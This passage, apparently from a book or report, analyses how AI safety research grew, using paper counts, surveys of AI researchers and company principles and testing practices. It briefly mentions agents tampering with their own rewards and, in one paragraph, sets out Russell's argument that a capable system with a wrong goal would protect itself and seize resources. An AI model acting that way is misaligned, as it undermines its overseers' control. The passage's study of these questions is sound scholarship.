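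$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant papers found}}{\text{all papers found}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant papers found}}{\text{all relevant papers that exist}}$$

Reading a sample of results gives an estimate of precision but not of recall, which depends on the papers the search missed. The queries that Juric and colleagues printed suggest recall was low for some topics. Their query for distribution shift required the phrase "distributional shift", so it probably missed papers that only used "distribution shift". Their query for robustness was "adversarial examples", which would miss a paper on making a classifier work with a new scanner. A proof about biased algorithms counted under fairness only if its record contained the word "ethics".

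The searches also seem to have found a good deal of older work. Fuzzy systems (929 articles) and genetic algorithms (738), techniques that long predate deep learning, were among the most common keywords in the results. Many of the researchers using them had probably been building readable models for years without any new worry about AI.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested their lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand. The safety terms matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the others, perhaps partly because the list included "testing" and "validation", which machine learning papers use for ordinary checks. The 41% cannot apply to the field as a whole, since only about 12% of the 102,329 conference papers in the study matched any term on either list. Even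 so, a language model rejected nearly half of those matches, leaving 6,442 papers on safety or ethics.

False matches are a big problem because safety papers are rare. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 papers are about safety, and a search finds 90% of them but also matches 10% of the rest. It returns 1,800 safety papers and 9,800 others, so only 16% of the results are relevant.

Keyword searches return false matches, so Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read the results for their review. In November 2023 they searched for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They got 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from 11 influential ones, and kept 383, or about one in seven. The rejected papers included work that applied to only one narrow domain, as well as false matches. Among the papers they kept, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in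 data, and the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards.

Neither Juric and colleagues nor Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compared their yearly numbers with the total for all AI research. Their graphs therefore show that safety research grew, but not that it grew faster than AI research overall.

### Following citations

Papers on the same problem tend to cite each other even if they use different words, so Toner and Acharya counted safety research using a map of science from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which groups publications into clusters by their citations. They looked for clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of their safety keywords. They found 42, read 20 to 30 titles from each, and kept 13. They then read a random sample of abstracts from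 each remaining cluster and dropped those in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

Eight clusters remained, in three areas. The last column applies their estimate of relevance to each cluster's size.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,900 |
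| Total | 8 | 15,197 | 12,700 |

In reward learning, a system learns its goal from people instead of being given a fixed one. Toner and Acharya were least sure about this area, because much of the work seemed to be about making robots more responsive to their users. They also give two different estimates, in different places, of the share of relevant papers in one of its clusters: 81% and 56%. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about 12,400.

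Clusters consisting mostly of AI research contained over 1.9 million papers, so the eight safety clusters made up

$$\frac{15{,}197}{1{,}900{,}000} \approx 0.8\%$$

This method can find papers that a keyword search would miss, but it keeps or drops each cluster whole. One cluster of 864 papers on data visualisation and related subjects was 28% relevant, so dropping it lost about 240 papers on interpretability. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the field's best-known agenda, is not in the eight clusters either. It is in a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI, whose most-cited work is Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*. The count is also hard to repeat, because CSET redrew the map in August 2021 and the original clusters no longer exist.

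### Having a model read the abstracts

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a public data project that works with CSET's analysts, also trained a model to classify papers according to a definition. ETO counts research that helps AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes robustness, explainability, bias, alignment, monitoring and research on AI systems that cooperate with people. ETO normally excludes research agendas, so *Concrete Problems* would probably not count either.

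CSET staff labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules for predicting whether an article was about safety, used them to label many more articles, and trained its model on those labels. Most of the rules ETO describes rely on keywords, but it also mentions publication year as a clue. If the model learned that recent articles are more likely to be about safety, its counts would overstate the growth in safety research.

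More recent counts use general-purpose language models, which can distinguish from an abstract whether "alignment" means lining up two images or making a system do what people want. A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the main machine learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety in the narrow sense, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general research.

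Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, applied much the same classes to 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They think the narrow definition is wrong, but adopted it because leading AI companies use it in their safety policies. Their first pass kept any paper that might be about safety or ethics. A second, more detailed pass dropped those that mentioned the subject only as a side note, leaving 2,182 of 3,172 candidate safety papers.

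They then had a model from another company repeat the work on a sample. The two models agreed 85% of the time about which papers to drop in the second pass, but this sounds better than it is. Since most papers passed, two models that answered at random in the same proportions would also have agreed often. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

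Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance, which was about 72%. This gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.72}{1 - 0.72} \approx 0.46$$

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers reviewed the 34 papers in dispute and sided with the original model on 29. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so they could have made the same mistakes without anyone noticing.

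### Count and share

The three-conference count gives the clearest yearly series for safety in the narrow sense:

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
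| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2019 to 2026 the number of safety papers rose 111-fold, but the conferences also accepted 4.4 times as many papers. To find out how much faster safety grew than everything else, divide one by the other:

$$\text{growth in share} = \frac{999/9}{11{,}979/2{,}701} = \frac{111}{4.4} \approx 25$$

If safety had kept its 2019 share, it would have had about 40 papers in 2026 instead of 999. That would still have been a fourfold increase, which someone looking only at the count might have mistaken for growing concern.

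The 25-fold figure is sensitive to small errors, though, because it starts from nine papers. If the model had missed five safety papers from 2019, the rise would be 16-fold. Measured from 2020, it is 12-fold. Silva and Oduro also start from 2020 and report that the share of safety papers rose 13-fold by 2025, from 0.5% to 6.4%, while their number rose 38-fold, from 34 to 1,282.

The two counts agree closely for the later years, with both putting safety at 1.5% in 2023 and about 4% in 2024. They cover many of the same papers and both used DeepSeek models with similar instructions, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. But the increase from 2023 to 2024 is too large for small errors to explain.

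### How ETO's share stayed at 2%

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022. The yearly number grew by 315%, but safety made up "only 2%" of AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023. The yearly number grew by 312%, but safety's share was still about 2% because, the report explained, AI research as a whole was growing too.

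This explanation does not account for a flat share. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, AI research grew by 121% between 2017 and 2022, much less than safety research did. Growth of 315% multiplies a number by 4.15, and growth of 121% multiplies it by 2.21. Safety's share of each year's articles must therefore have risen:

$$\frac{4.15}{2.21} \approx 1.9$$

The 2% is probably a pooled figure, the number of safety articles from all six years divided by the number of AI articles from the same years. ETO's rounded totals give 30,000 out of 1.2 million, or 2.5%. If both kinds of research grew at a steady rate, safety's share would have been about 1.7% in 2017 and 3.2% in 2022. The pooled figure does not show this near-doubling. It was also unlikely to change much in the following year's release, because the two periods share five of their six years.

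ETO's totals are also less stable than they seem. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with authors from American organisations and gives their share as 21%, which implies a total of about 56,000. Each release drops one year and adds another, so the rise from 30,000 to 45,000 would mean that there were 15,000 more articles in 2023 than in 2017, and the rise to 56,000 would mean about 11,000 more in 2024 than in 2018. If growth was steady in the early years, this implies a drop from roughly 17,000 articles in 2023 to about 14,000 in 2024, although safety papers at the three conferences more than tripled in 2024. ETO probably revised its data between releases, or had not yet indexed all the articles from 2024.

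### Why the estimates differ

| Count | Years | What counts as safety | Safety papers | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three conferences | 2019 | Narrow definition | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| Silva and Oduro | 2020 | Narrow definition | 34 | 6,946 | 0.5% |
| Toner and Acharya | Up to 2021 | Robustness, interpretability, reward learning | 15,197 | 1.9 million | 0.8% |
| ETO | 2017–2022 | Very broad definition | 30,000 | 1.2 million | 2.5% |
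| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | Broad definition, without papers on ethics | 2,874 | 102,329 | 2.8% |

Counts of safety papers depend most on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro tested this on the papers that their study shared with Roytburg and Miller's. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27% in that class on their first pass, with 31% under reliability and explainability, 10% under ethics and 32% under general research. Agreement was much higher on ethics, where 81% of the papers stayed in the same class.

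A broad count of the same papers can therefore be almost four times as large as a narrow one. Only part of the gap comes from deliberately leaving out papers on reliability. Almost a third of the papers did not seem to be about safety or reliability. Silva and Oduro say such papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give the example of "conservative" reinforcement learning.

The groups also divided by different totals, so a share of one total cannot be converted into a share of the other. ETO's 1.2 million articles come from journals and conferences of every kind, and about 15% are on robotics. The three machine learning conferences are selective, and their reviewers' tastes affect which papers are accepted.

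Toner and Acharya's 0.8% is lower than ETO's 2.5% partly because their citation clusters include papers from before 2014, when there was little safety research. They also left out fairness and missed papers scattered across other clusters. ETO's figure measures something broader over a more recent period, so it does not contradict their statement that safety "may make up less than 1 percent" of AI research.

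### What grew first

Work on robustness began to grow quickly well before work on safety in the narrow sense. Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. Growth began slowly around 2015, soon after the first papers on adversarial examples, and accelerated around 2017. More than 70% of the papers in these clusters belong to one cluster that is almost entirely about adversarial examples.

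The number of interpretability papers also grew rapidly in the second half of the decade. The United States published the most, with the European Union close behind. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 privacy law may have encouraged this, because it raised the prospect of a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. If so, some of the growth came from regulation rather than a change of mind among researchers. Research on reward learning began earlier and grew more slowly, and its three most-cited papers date from 2000 to 2009.

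These are raw counts, but robustness research started from so few papers that it must also have grown as a share of AI research. This is less certain for interpretability, because one of its two clusters, with 1,483 papers, is about extracting readable rules from neural networks, which some researchers were already doing in the 1990s.

From 2019 to 2022 the three main conferences accepted 16,042 papers, of which 114 (0.7%) were about safety in the narrow sense. In 2020, the ten conferences covered by Silva and Oduro published 318 papers on ethics, more than nine times as many as on safety. Three of the ten specialise in ethics, but even without them there would have been several times as many papers on ethics as on safety.

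Both language-model studies have a separate class for reliability and explainability, but neither reports its yearly numbers, which would show directly whether this work was already common at the main conferences before 2022. Anyone could calculate them for the three-conference count, whose data are public. For now, the contrast depends on comparing studies with different methods and different sets of papers.

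Part of the growth after 2022 comes from how Silva and Oduro classify papers. They count work on attacks against image classifiers as reliability, but work on attacks against language models as safety. Many researchers moved from the first to the second, so their new papers counted as safety, though their motives may not have changed. This rule may also explain why the two studies disagree about the early papers. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, while in Silva and Oduro's count, interpretability made up more than half of the 34 papers from 2020.

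Most of the new papers also did not deal with the dangers that Bostrom wrote about. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 deal with scheming and deception, control of untrusted systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Alignment training includes the methods that companies use to make chatbots follow instructions, so it is commercially useful even to people who do not worry about loss of control.

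The work spread beyond the small group that started it. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one. The search probably missed about a tenth of such links, far too few to explain the difference.

### Unpublished and relabelled work

Conference papers are a poor record of the early narrow field because much of its work appeared elsewhere. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* covers research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It includes a paper only if concern about such AI motivated it. It lists 92 technical papers and reports from 2019 and 82 from 2020, along with 125 blog posts and other web pages from 2019 and 161 from 2020.

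Riedel and Deibel warn that a blog post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper and that they collected posts haphazardly. They could not explain the fall in formal papers in 2020, but suggested the pandemic, papers they had not yet found, or a shift to other formats as possible causes. Juric and colleagues note that MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its work. The nine conference papers from 2019 therefore understate how much narrow safety research people were doing. They are still good evidence of how little of it reached the main conferences, and so of how far it was from the mainstream.

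When a subject becomes popular, researchers have a reason to describe their existing work in its terms. A keyword search will count that work, and a language model that sees only the abstract may also accept it. To avoid this, Riedel and Deibel left out any paper that its authors would probably have written even if they had not been worried about transformative AI. This test of motive excludes most research on adversarial examples.

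But motives are hard to judge from outside. One compiler of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* said in a discussion of the database that its papers by Hendrycks, a researcher known for robustness tests, were "very borderline". The compiler would no longer include them, because that work would probably have happened anyway.

Conversely, some authors might avoid mentioning transformative AI for the sake of appearances, so Riedel and Deibel included papers that never mention it. Avoiding it would have been sensible in the mid-2010s, given the reception David Krueger got in Montreal. If authors hid their concern about advanced AI early on and advertised it later, counts based on abstracts would be too low at the start and too high at the end. The real growth in narrow safety research would then be smaller than the 13-fold or 25-fold rise in its share, though no one has measured by how much.

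## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys from 2016 on show what AI researchers thought about safety. Paper counts cannot show this, because most researchers in the 2010s wrote nothing on the subject. Earlier surveys of AI experts mostly asked for forecasts. For example, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and what risks they saw in it. No survey from the start of the decade seems to have asked whether safety research deserved more priority.

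### From half to two thirds

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers that question in May and June 2016, just as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was coming out, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Respondents chose from five answers, from "much less" priority than now to "much more". Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked a similar question in the autumn of 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). AI Impacts, a research organisation that Katja Grace co-founded, repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the 2022 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives those from 2023.

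| Survey | Whom the researchers contacted | Answered | Response rate | Wanted more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 of 1,634 | 21% | 48% |
| 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018, and participants from 2016 | 524 of 3,030 | 17% | 68% |
| 2022 | Half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 of about 4,271 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | Authors at six leading venues in 2022 | 2,778 of 18,459 | 15% | 70% |

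The researchers kept the surveys short by giving most questions to a random part of the sample. Only 284 people got the priority question in 2019, and 1,329 answered it in 2023.

Later publications give the 2016 figure as 47% or 49%, but the original paper's text gives 48%. Its supplementary table lists 35% for "more" and 12% for "much more", which add up to the 47% that Zhang and colleagues cite. Rounding can explain this difference, since values such as 35.4% and 12.4% would appear in the table as 35% and 12% but add up to 47.8%, which rounds to 48%. The 49% comes from AI Impacts' 2022 page, which lists 35% and 14%. That page also lists 38% for "about the same" where the original has 41%, a difference rounding cannot explain. AI Impacts had probably processed the old data slightly differently. The best figure to cite is 48%, though a one-point difference does not affect the argument.

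The full answers show where the rise came from. The 2016 column uses AI Impacts' recount, and the 2023 column uses AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. All figures are rounded percentages.

| Answer | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Less | 8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| About the same | 38 | 24 | 20 | 22 |
| More | 35 | 38 | 35 | 36 |
| Much more | 14 | 30 | 33 | 34 |
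| Don't know | not offered | 3 | not offered | not offered |

Between 2016 and 2022, the share of researchers answering "more" did not change, while "much more" gained 19 points and "about the same" lost 18. The share who wanted less fell only from 13% to 11%, so safety research gained support mainly among people who had been content with its existing priority. Three in ten researchers had still not asked for more of it, although Pillay (2024) wrote in *TIME* that they "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research.

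Grace ran another survey in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, which Grace (2025) posted on 31 October 2025, still described the results as "coming soon", and the published series appears to end with 2023. In a newer survey on a different question, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

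### Different definitions

The rise from 48% in 2016 to 68% in 2019 may not mean that researchers changed their minds, because the two groups of respondents had read different definitions of safety. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than at improving its capabilities. Their examples were interpretability, formal verification, policy and "long-term existential risks from AI systems". Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Their examples were interpretability, robustness to distribution shift or adversarial inputs, and alignment with the operator's true intentions.

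A researcher who worked on adversarial examples and thought Bostrom's worries were silly could easily have answered "more" in 2019 but hesitated to do so in 2016. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may explain the difference. Their survey also offered a "don't know" option, and without the eight people who chose it, their figure would be 70%.

The 2022 survey makes a better comparison because it used the 2016 definition and the same two conferences. It found 69%, so the wording did not create the rise between 2016 and 2022. Chance did not create it either. For the 284 people who got the question in 2019, the margin of error is

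$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68\times 0.32}{284}} \approx 0.054$$

or about five points each way. The 2016 margin was probably a little larger, since other questions in that survey went to between 213 and 232 people. A gap of 20 points is far outside both margins, whereas the differences between 68%, 69% and 70% mean nothing.

The rise also ended before ChatGPT came out. AI Impacts stopped accepting answers on 3 August 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The figure changed by one point over the following year, during intense publicity about AI.

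It is less clear how much of the rise happened in the 2010s. If the friendlier wording of 2019 added ten points, the comparable figure for that year would be 58%, and about half of the rise would have come after 2019. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly gave some respondents the old definition and others a version with one more example, research on finding and reducing bias in AI models. The answers did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.56), which suggests that wording has a smaller effect than ten points. But the experiment doesn't settle the matter, because adding an example to a list of four is a much smaller change than removing existential risk from it.

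The pool of researchers surveyed had also changed. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors in 2016. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 in 2022, drawn from only half of the authors at the same conferences, so the full pool had grown roughly fivefold. Even if everyone from 2016 had still been publishing there, they would have made up less than a fifth of it. Newcomers who already cared about safety could have produced the whole rise without any established researcher changing their mind. AI Impacts also re-contacted earlier participants, whose answers could show whether established researchers had changed their minds, but its summary of the 2022 results does not compare their answers over time.

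### Russell's argument and the 2019 ratings

The priority question mixes the broad and narrow senses of safety. Another question from 2016 is closer to the narrow sense. Respondents read an excerpt in which Stuart Russell argues, much as Bostrom and Omohundro do, that a capable system with the wrong goal would protect itself and acquire resources.

Russell adds a mathematical point: when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its goal depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. As he puts it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a self-driving car whose only goal is to reach the airport as soon as possible would give up any amount of the passenger's comfort, or of the safety of people on the pavement, to save a second.

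Respondents then rated how important this problem is and how valuable it is to work on it today, compared with other problems in AI. AI Impacts repeated both questions:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose one of the top two answers on importance | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Not a real problem, or not an important one | 30% | 18% | 14% |
| More valuable to work on today than other problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
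| Less valuable to work on today than other problems | 63% | 40% | 30% |

In 2016, most researchers accepted that Russell had found a problem of at least moderate importance, but only one in twelve thought working on it was a better use of time than the field's other problems. These views are consistent if the researchers believed highly advanced AI was far away. They also fit David Krueger's experience that colleagues by then accepted safety as a speciality but did not share his concern.

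Opinion on this narrower question also shifted a good deal before ChatGPT, and by 2023 researchers were about evenly divided. The change could have come at any time between 2016 and 2022, because Zhang and colleagues' report on the governance part of their 2019 survey does not include Russell's argument. Publications lagged behind opinion, and as late as 2022 only about 1% of papers at the main machine learning conferences were about safety in the narrow sense.

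In 2019, Zhang and colleagues measured concern with safety indirectly by asking AI researchers how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the next ten years. Each respondent rated five issues, picked at random, on a scale from 0 to 3. Bias in criminal justice had the highest average rating (2.59), followed by the safety of self-driving cars (2.58) and critical failures of AI systems (2.57), such as a regional power cut lasting several days or a trillion-dollar market crash. Making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" came tenth with 2.35, a statistically significant difference from critical failures. In a separate survey of the American public, the same issue averaged 2.55.

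The ratings show that in 2019, a year and a half after the Tempe crash, researchers were somewhat more concerned about failures they could picture than about alignment as a general goal. They cannot show much more, because 12 of the 13 issues scored above 2 ("somewhat important") and respondents did not have to choose between them.

### More than what?

"More than now" refers to a different amount of research each year. Suppose respondent *i* thinks safety should get a share *dᵢ* of research, and the actual share in year *t* is *cₜ*. If everyone knows the actual share, then

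$$\text{share answering "more"} = \text{share of respondents with } d_i > c_t$$

If five researchers want safety to make up 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of research, respectively, four of them will ask for more when its share is 1.5%. If its share grows to 3.5% and none of them changes their mind, only two will. The proportion asking for more falls from 80% to 40% because two more researchers now have as much safety research as they wanted.

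Safety research grew between 2019 and 2023, even as a share of all papers, yet the share of researchers asking for more stayed at about 70%. If respondents were comparing the existing amount of research with the amount they wanted, the amount they wanted must have grown too. The same reasoning makes the earlier 20-point rise in this share more impressive, since the amount of research had already increased. It also makes the 2016 result look less favorable to safety research than it first seems. There was so little safety research then, at least in the narrow sense, that "more" could have meant a few dozen extra papers, and half of the respondents still did not ask for it.

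But the model assumes that respondents know how much safety research there is, and many probably did not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Respondents with little exposure may have answered "more" to express general approval, which could stay at 70% however much research there was. Or researchers may have thought the need for safety work had grown as AI systems became more capable. Distinguishing rising ambition from approval or a growing need would require asking respondents for an amount, such as the percentage of research funding that should go to safety, which these surveys did not do.

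The answers also don't show what kind of research respondents wanted more of. Someone who answered "more" in 2016 might have been thinking of formal verification or of the risk of human extinction. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of reliability and security research separately, and notes that earlier surveys had not produced such a ranking.

### The people who did not answer

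More than four in five of the people contacted in 2019 did not reply. Let *r* be the response rate, *p* the share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety and *q* the unknown share among everyone else. The true share is

$$rp + (1-r)q$$

With *r* = 0.17 and *p* = 0.68, the first term is about 0.12. The true share was therefore between 12%, if none of the non-respondents wanted more priority for safety, and 95% (0.12 + 0.83), if all of them did. The same calculation for 2016 gives a range from 10% to 89%. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so without further assumptions the surveys do not prove that support rose.

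These extremes are implausible because they would require non-respondents to be unanimous. A smaller bias is more realistic. If 46% of non-respondents in 2019 wanted more priority for safety, compared with 68% of respondents, the true share would have been only half. The measured rise is more reliable than the share measured in any one year, because a bias of roughly the same size in every survey would mostly cancel out when comparing years.

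The researchers took several steps to reduce bias in who responded. In 2016 Grace and colleagues kept the survey to about 12 minutes, paid participants and left the subject out of the invitation. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". People who disliked questions about AI risk could still have left on seeing them, but few did. According to AI Impacts, about 15% of those who looked at the questions in 2023 left without answering any, or roughly 3% of everyone contacted. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Most non-respondents therefore never saw the questions.

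The researchers also looked up public information about people who had not replied. In 2016, respondents had on average 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for non-respondents. Grace and colleagues described the differences as small, which seems an understatement. In 2019, 33% of respondents were doctoral students, compared with 20% of non-respondents. The surveys therefore overrepresent junior researchers. This matters only if senior researchers think differently, and on one related question they mostly did not. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. The figure was 56% among those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% among those with 20 or more years in their field.

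However, the 2023 survey may have slightly understated support for safety. Women were about two thirds as likely as the average person contacted to answer it, and in 2019 men had given safety a significantly lower priority than other respondents did.

Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs, which suggests that people already worried about AI did not dominate the sample. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole group. This is a good check for bias in the answers to the extinction question, but AI Impacts does not report a similar one for the priority question.

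Grace wrote the *FAQ* to defend her own surveys, and the 2016 survey had support from Bostrom's institute, FLI and Open Philanthropy, all of which wanted more safety research. These interests are a reason to read the surveys' wording and methods closely, and the researchers published both. Overall, the checks make a large bias unlikely, but they do not rule out one of about ten points.

### Support from people outside the field

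The surveys are useful mainly for showing what people who did not work on safety thought. In 2019, only 42 of the 284 people who got the safety questions rated themselves "very familiar" with safety research, which the survey described as having worked on it. Even if all 42 wanted safety research to have more priority, 151 of the other 242 (62%) did too.

Familiarity with safety research made little difference. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more"), Zhang and colleagues' regression predicts an answer of 0.7 for someone who had never heard of it and 1.1 for someone who had worked on it. The relationship was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

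Respondents give up nothing by saying that society should prioritise something, however. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing a real trade-off when they asked about review before publication. If work was potentially harmful, its lead and senior authors would spend at least an hour discussing the ethics of publishing it, and might decide to withhold parts. Respondents were told to consider the time this would take researchers. Support was lower than for safety research in general but still a majority, with 20% agreeing strongly that research institutions should do this and 39% agreeing somewhat. Zhang and colleagues did not ask respondents whether they had ever held such a discussion about their own papers.

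## What companies changed in practice

AI researchers rarely decide what a company sells, so their support for safety research in surveys is little evidence of what happened to products. During the 2010s, technology companies published principles, their engineers developed methods for testing and documenting machine learning models, and engineers in the car industry began to write standards for automated driving. Interviews and surveys from 2018 to 2020 suggest that much of this had not yet become part of the daily work of the people building AI products.

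### Principles and partnerships

In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind) announced the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that would develop best practices and improve public understanding of AI. The founders planned to invite academics, nonprofits and specialists in policy and ethics onto its board, according to the press release *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (TelecomTV, 2016). DeepMind's co-founder Suleyman wrote of new models of "open collaboration and accountability" in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016).

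In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. The Partnership on AI averaged 1.89 on a scale where 2 meant "a fair amount of trust" and 3 meant "a great deal". Facebook, one of its founders, scored lowest of the American technology companies on the list.

Google published its own AI principles on 7 June 2018, after more than 3,000 employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US military. City AM's *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles* (2018) reported that the company promised, among other things, not to build weapons. Microsoft set out six principles the same year, including "reliability and safety".

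Google's *AI Principles* include a commitment that AI should be "built and tested for safety". Under it, the company is to test AI in constrained environments and monitor it after release "in appropriate cases". Google decides which cases are appropriate, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken this promise. The promise about weapons was more specific, so it was easy to see when Google dropped it from the principles in February 2025.

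Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. Transparency featured in 73 of the documents, justice or fairness in 68, and avoiding harm, a category that included safety and security, in 60. No principle appeared in all 84, and the same word often had different meanings in different documents.

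The guidelines also differed in who would do the checking. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection authorities and nonprofits were the main proponents of audits, while companies were the main advocates of technical solutions to make AI more transparent. An audit can let someone outside the company check whether it has kept its commitments, whereas a technical solution usually leaves the company in charge of the checking. The 84 documents are good evidence that by 2018 organisations wanted to be seen to care about these issues, but they contain almost no information about what anyone did.

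### Technical debt

Engineers at Google were meanwhile writing about a more practical problem: machine-learning models are quick to build but expensive to maintain, as Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Software engineers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that shortcuts taken now will create later. Taking shortcuts can be sensible, but the extra work grows the longer it is put off.

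Ordinary software is easier to maintain than a learned model because engineers can divide it into parts and change one without disturbing the others. A learned model mixes all its inputs together, so a change to one can alter how much weight the model should give to the rest. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model uses a signal from another team's system, and the signal has always been slightly wrong. The model will have learned to compensate for the error. If the other team corrects the signal without telling anyone, the model will still compensate for the old error, and its predictions will get worse.

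Two learned systems can also influence each other without any direct connection. If one chooses the products shown on a web page and the other chooses the reviews, a change to the first will change what people click on, and the second will learn from those clicks. The teams running them may not know why their results have changed.

Testing only the model misses most of these problems. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system may be at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest moving data in and out. Research papers of the time mostly reported scores for that 5%. The engineers were worried about maintenance costs, not harm to the public, and their paper shows that a company could have a commercial reason to work on reliability without any concern about safety.

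### The ML Test Score

Two years later, another Google team, again including Sculley, turned the company's experience with such systems into a checklist. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) describes 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. One data test is to write down rules for the inputs, such as that an adult is between one and ten feet tall, so that software can flag values that break them. One infrastructure test is to give a new model a small part of the traffic before it replaces the old one.

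A team gets half a point for a test if it runs it by hand and circulates the results, and a full point if a system runs it automatically and repeatedly. With *a* automated tests and *m* manual ones, a section's total is

$$S = a + \tfrac{1}{2}m$$

and the result for the whole system is the lowest of the four totals:

$$\text{ML Test Score} = \min\big(S_{\text{data}},\ S_{\text{model}},\ S_{\text{infrastructure}},\ S_{\text{monitoring}}\big)$$

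Suppose the company that sells the pneumonia classifier assesses itself and gets these results:

| Section | Automated tests | Manual tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Model development | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

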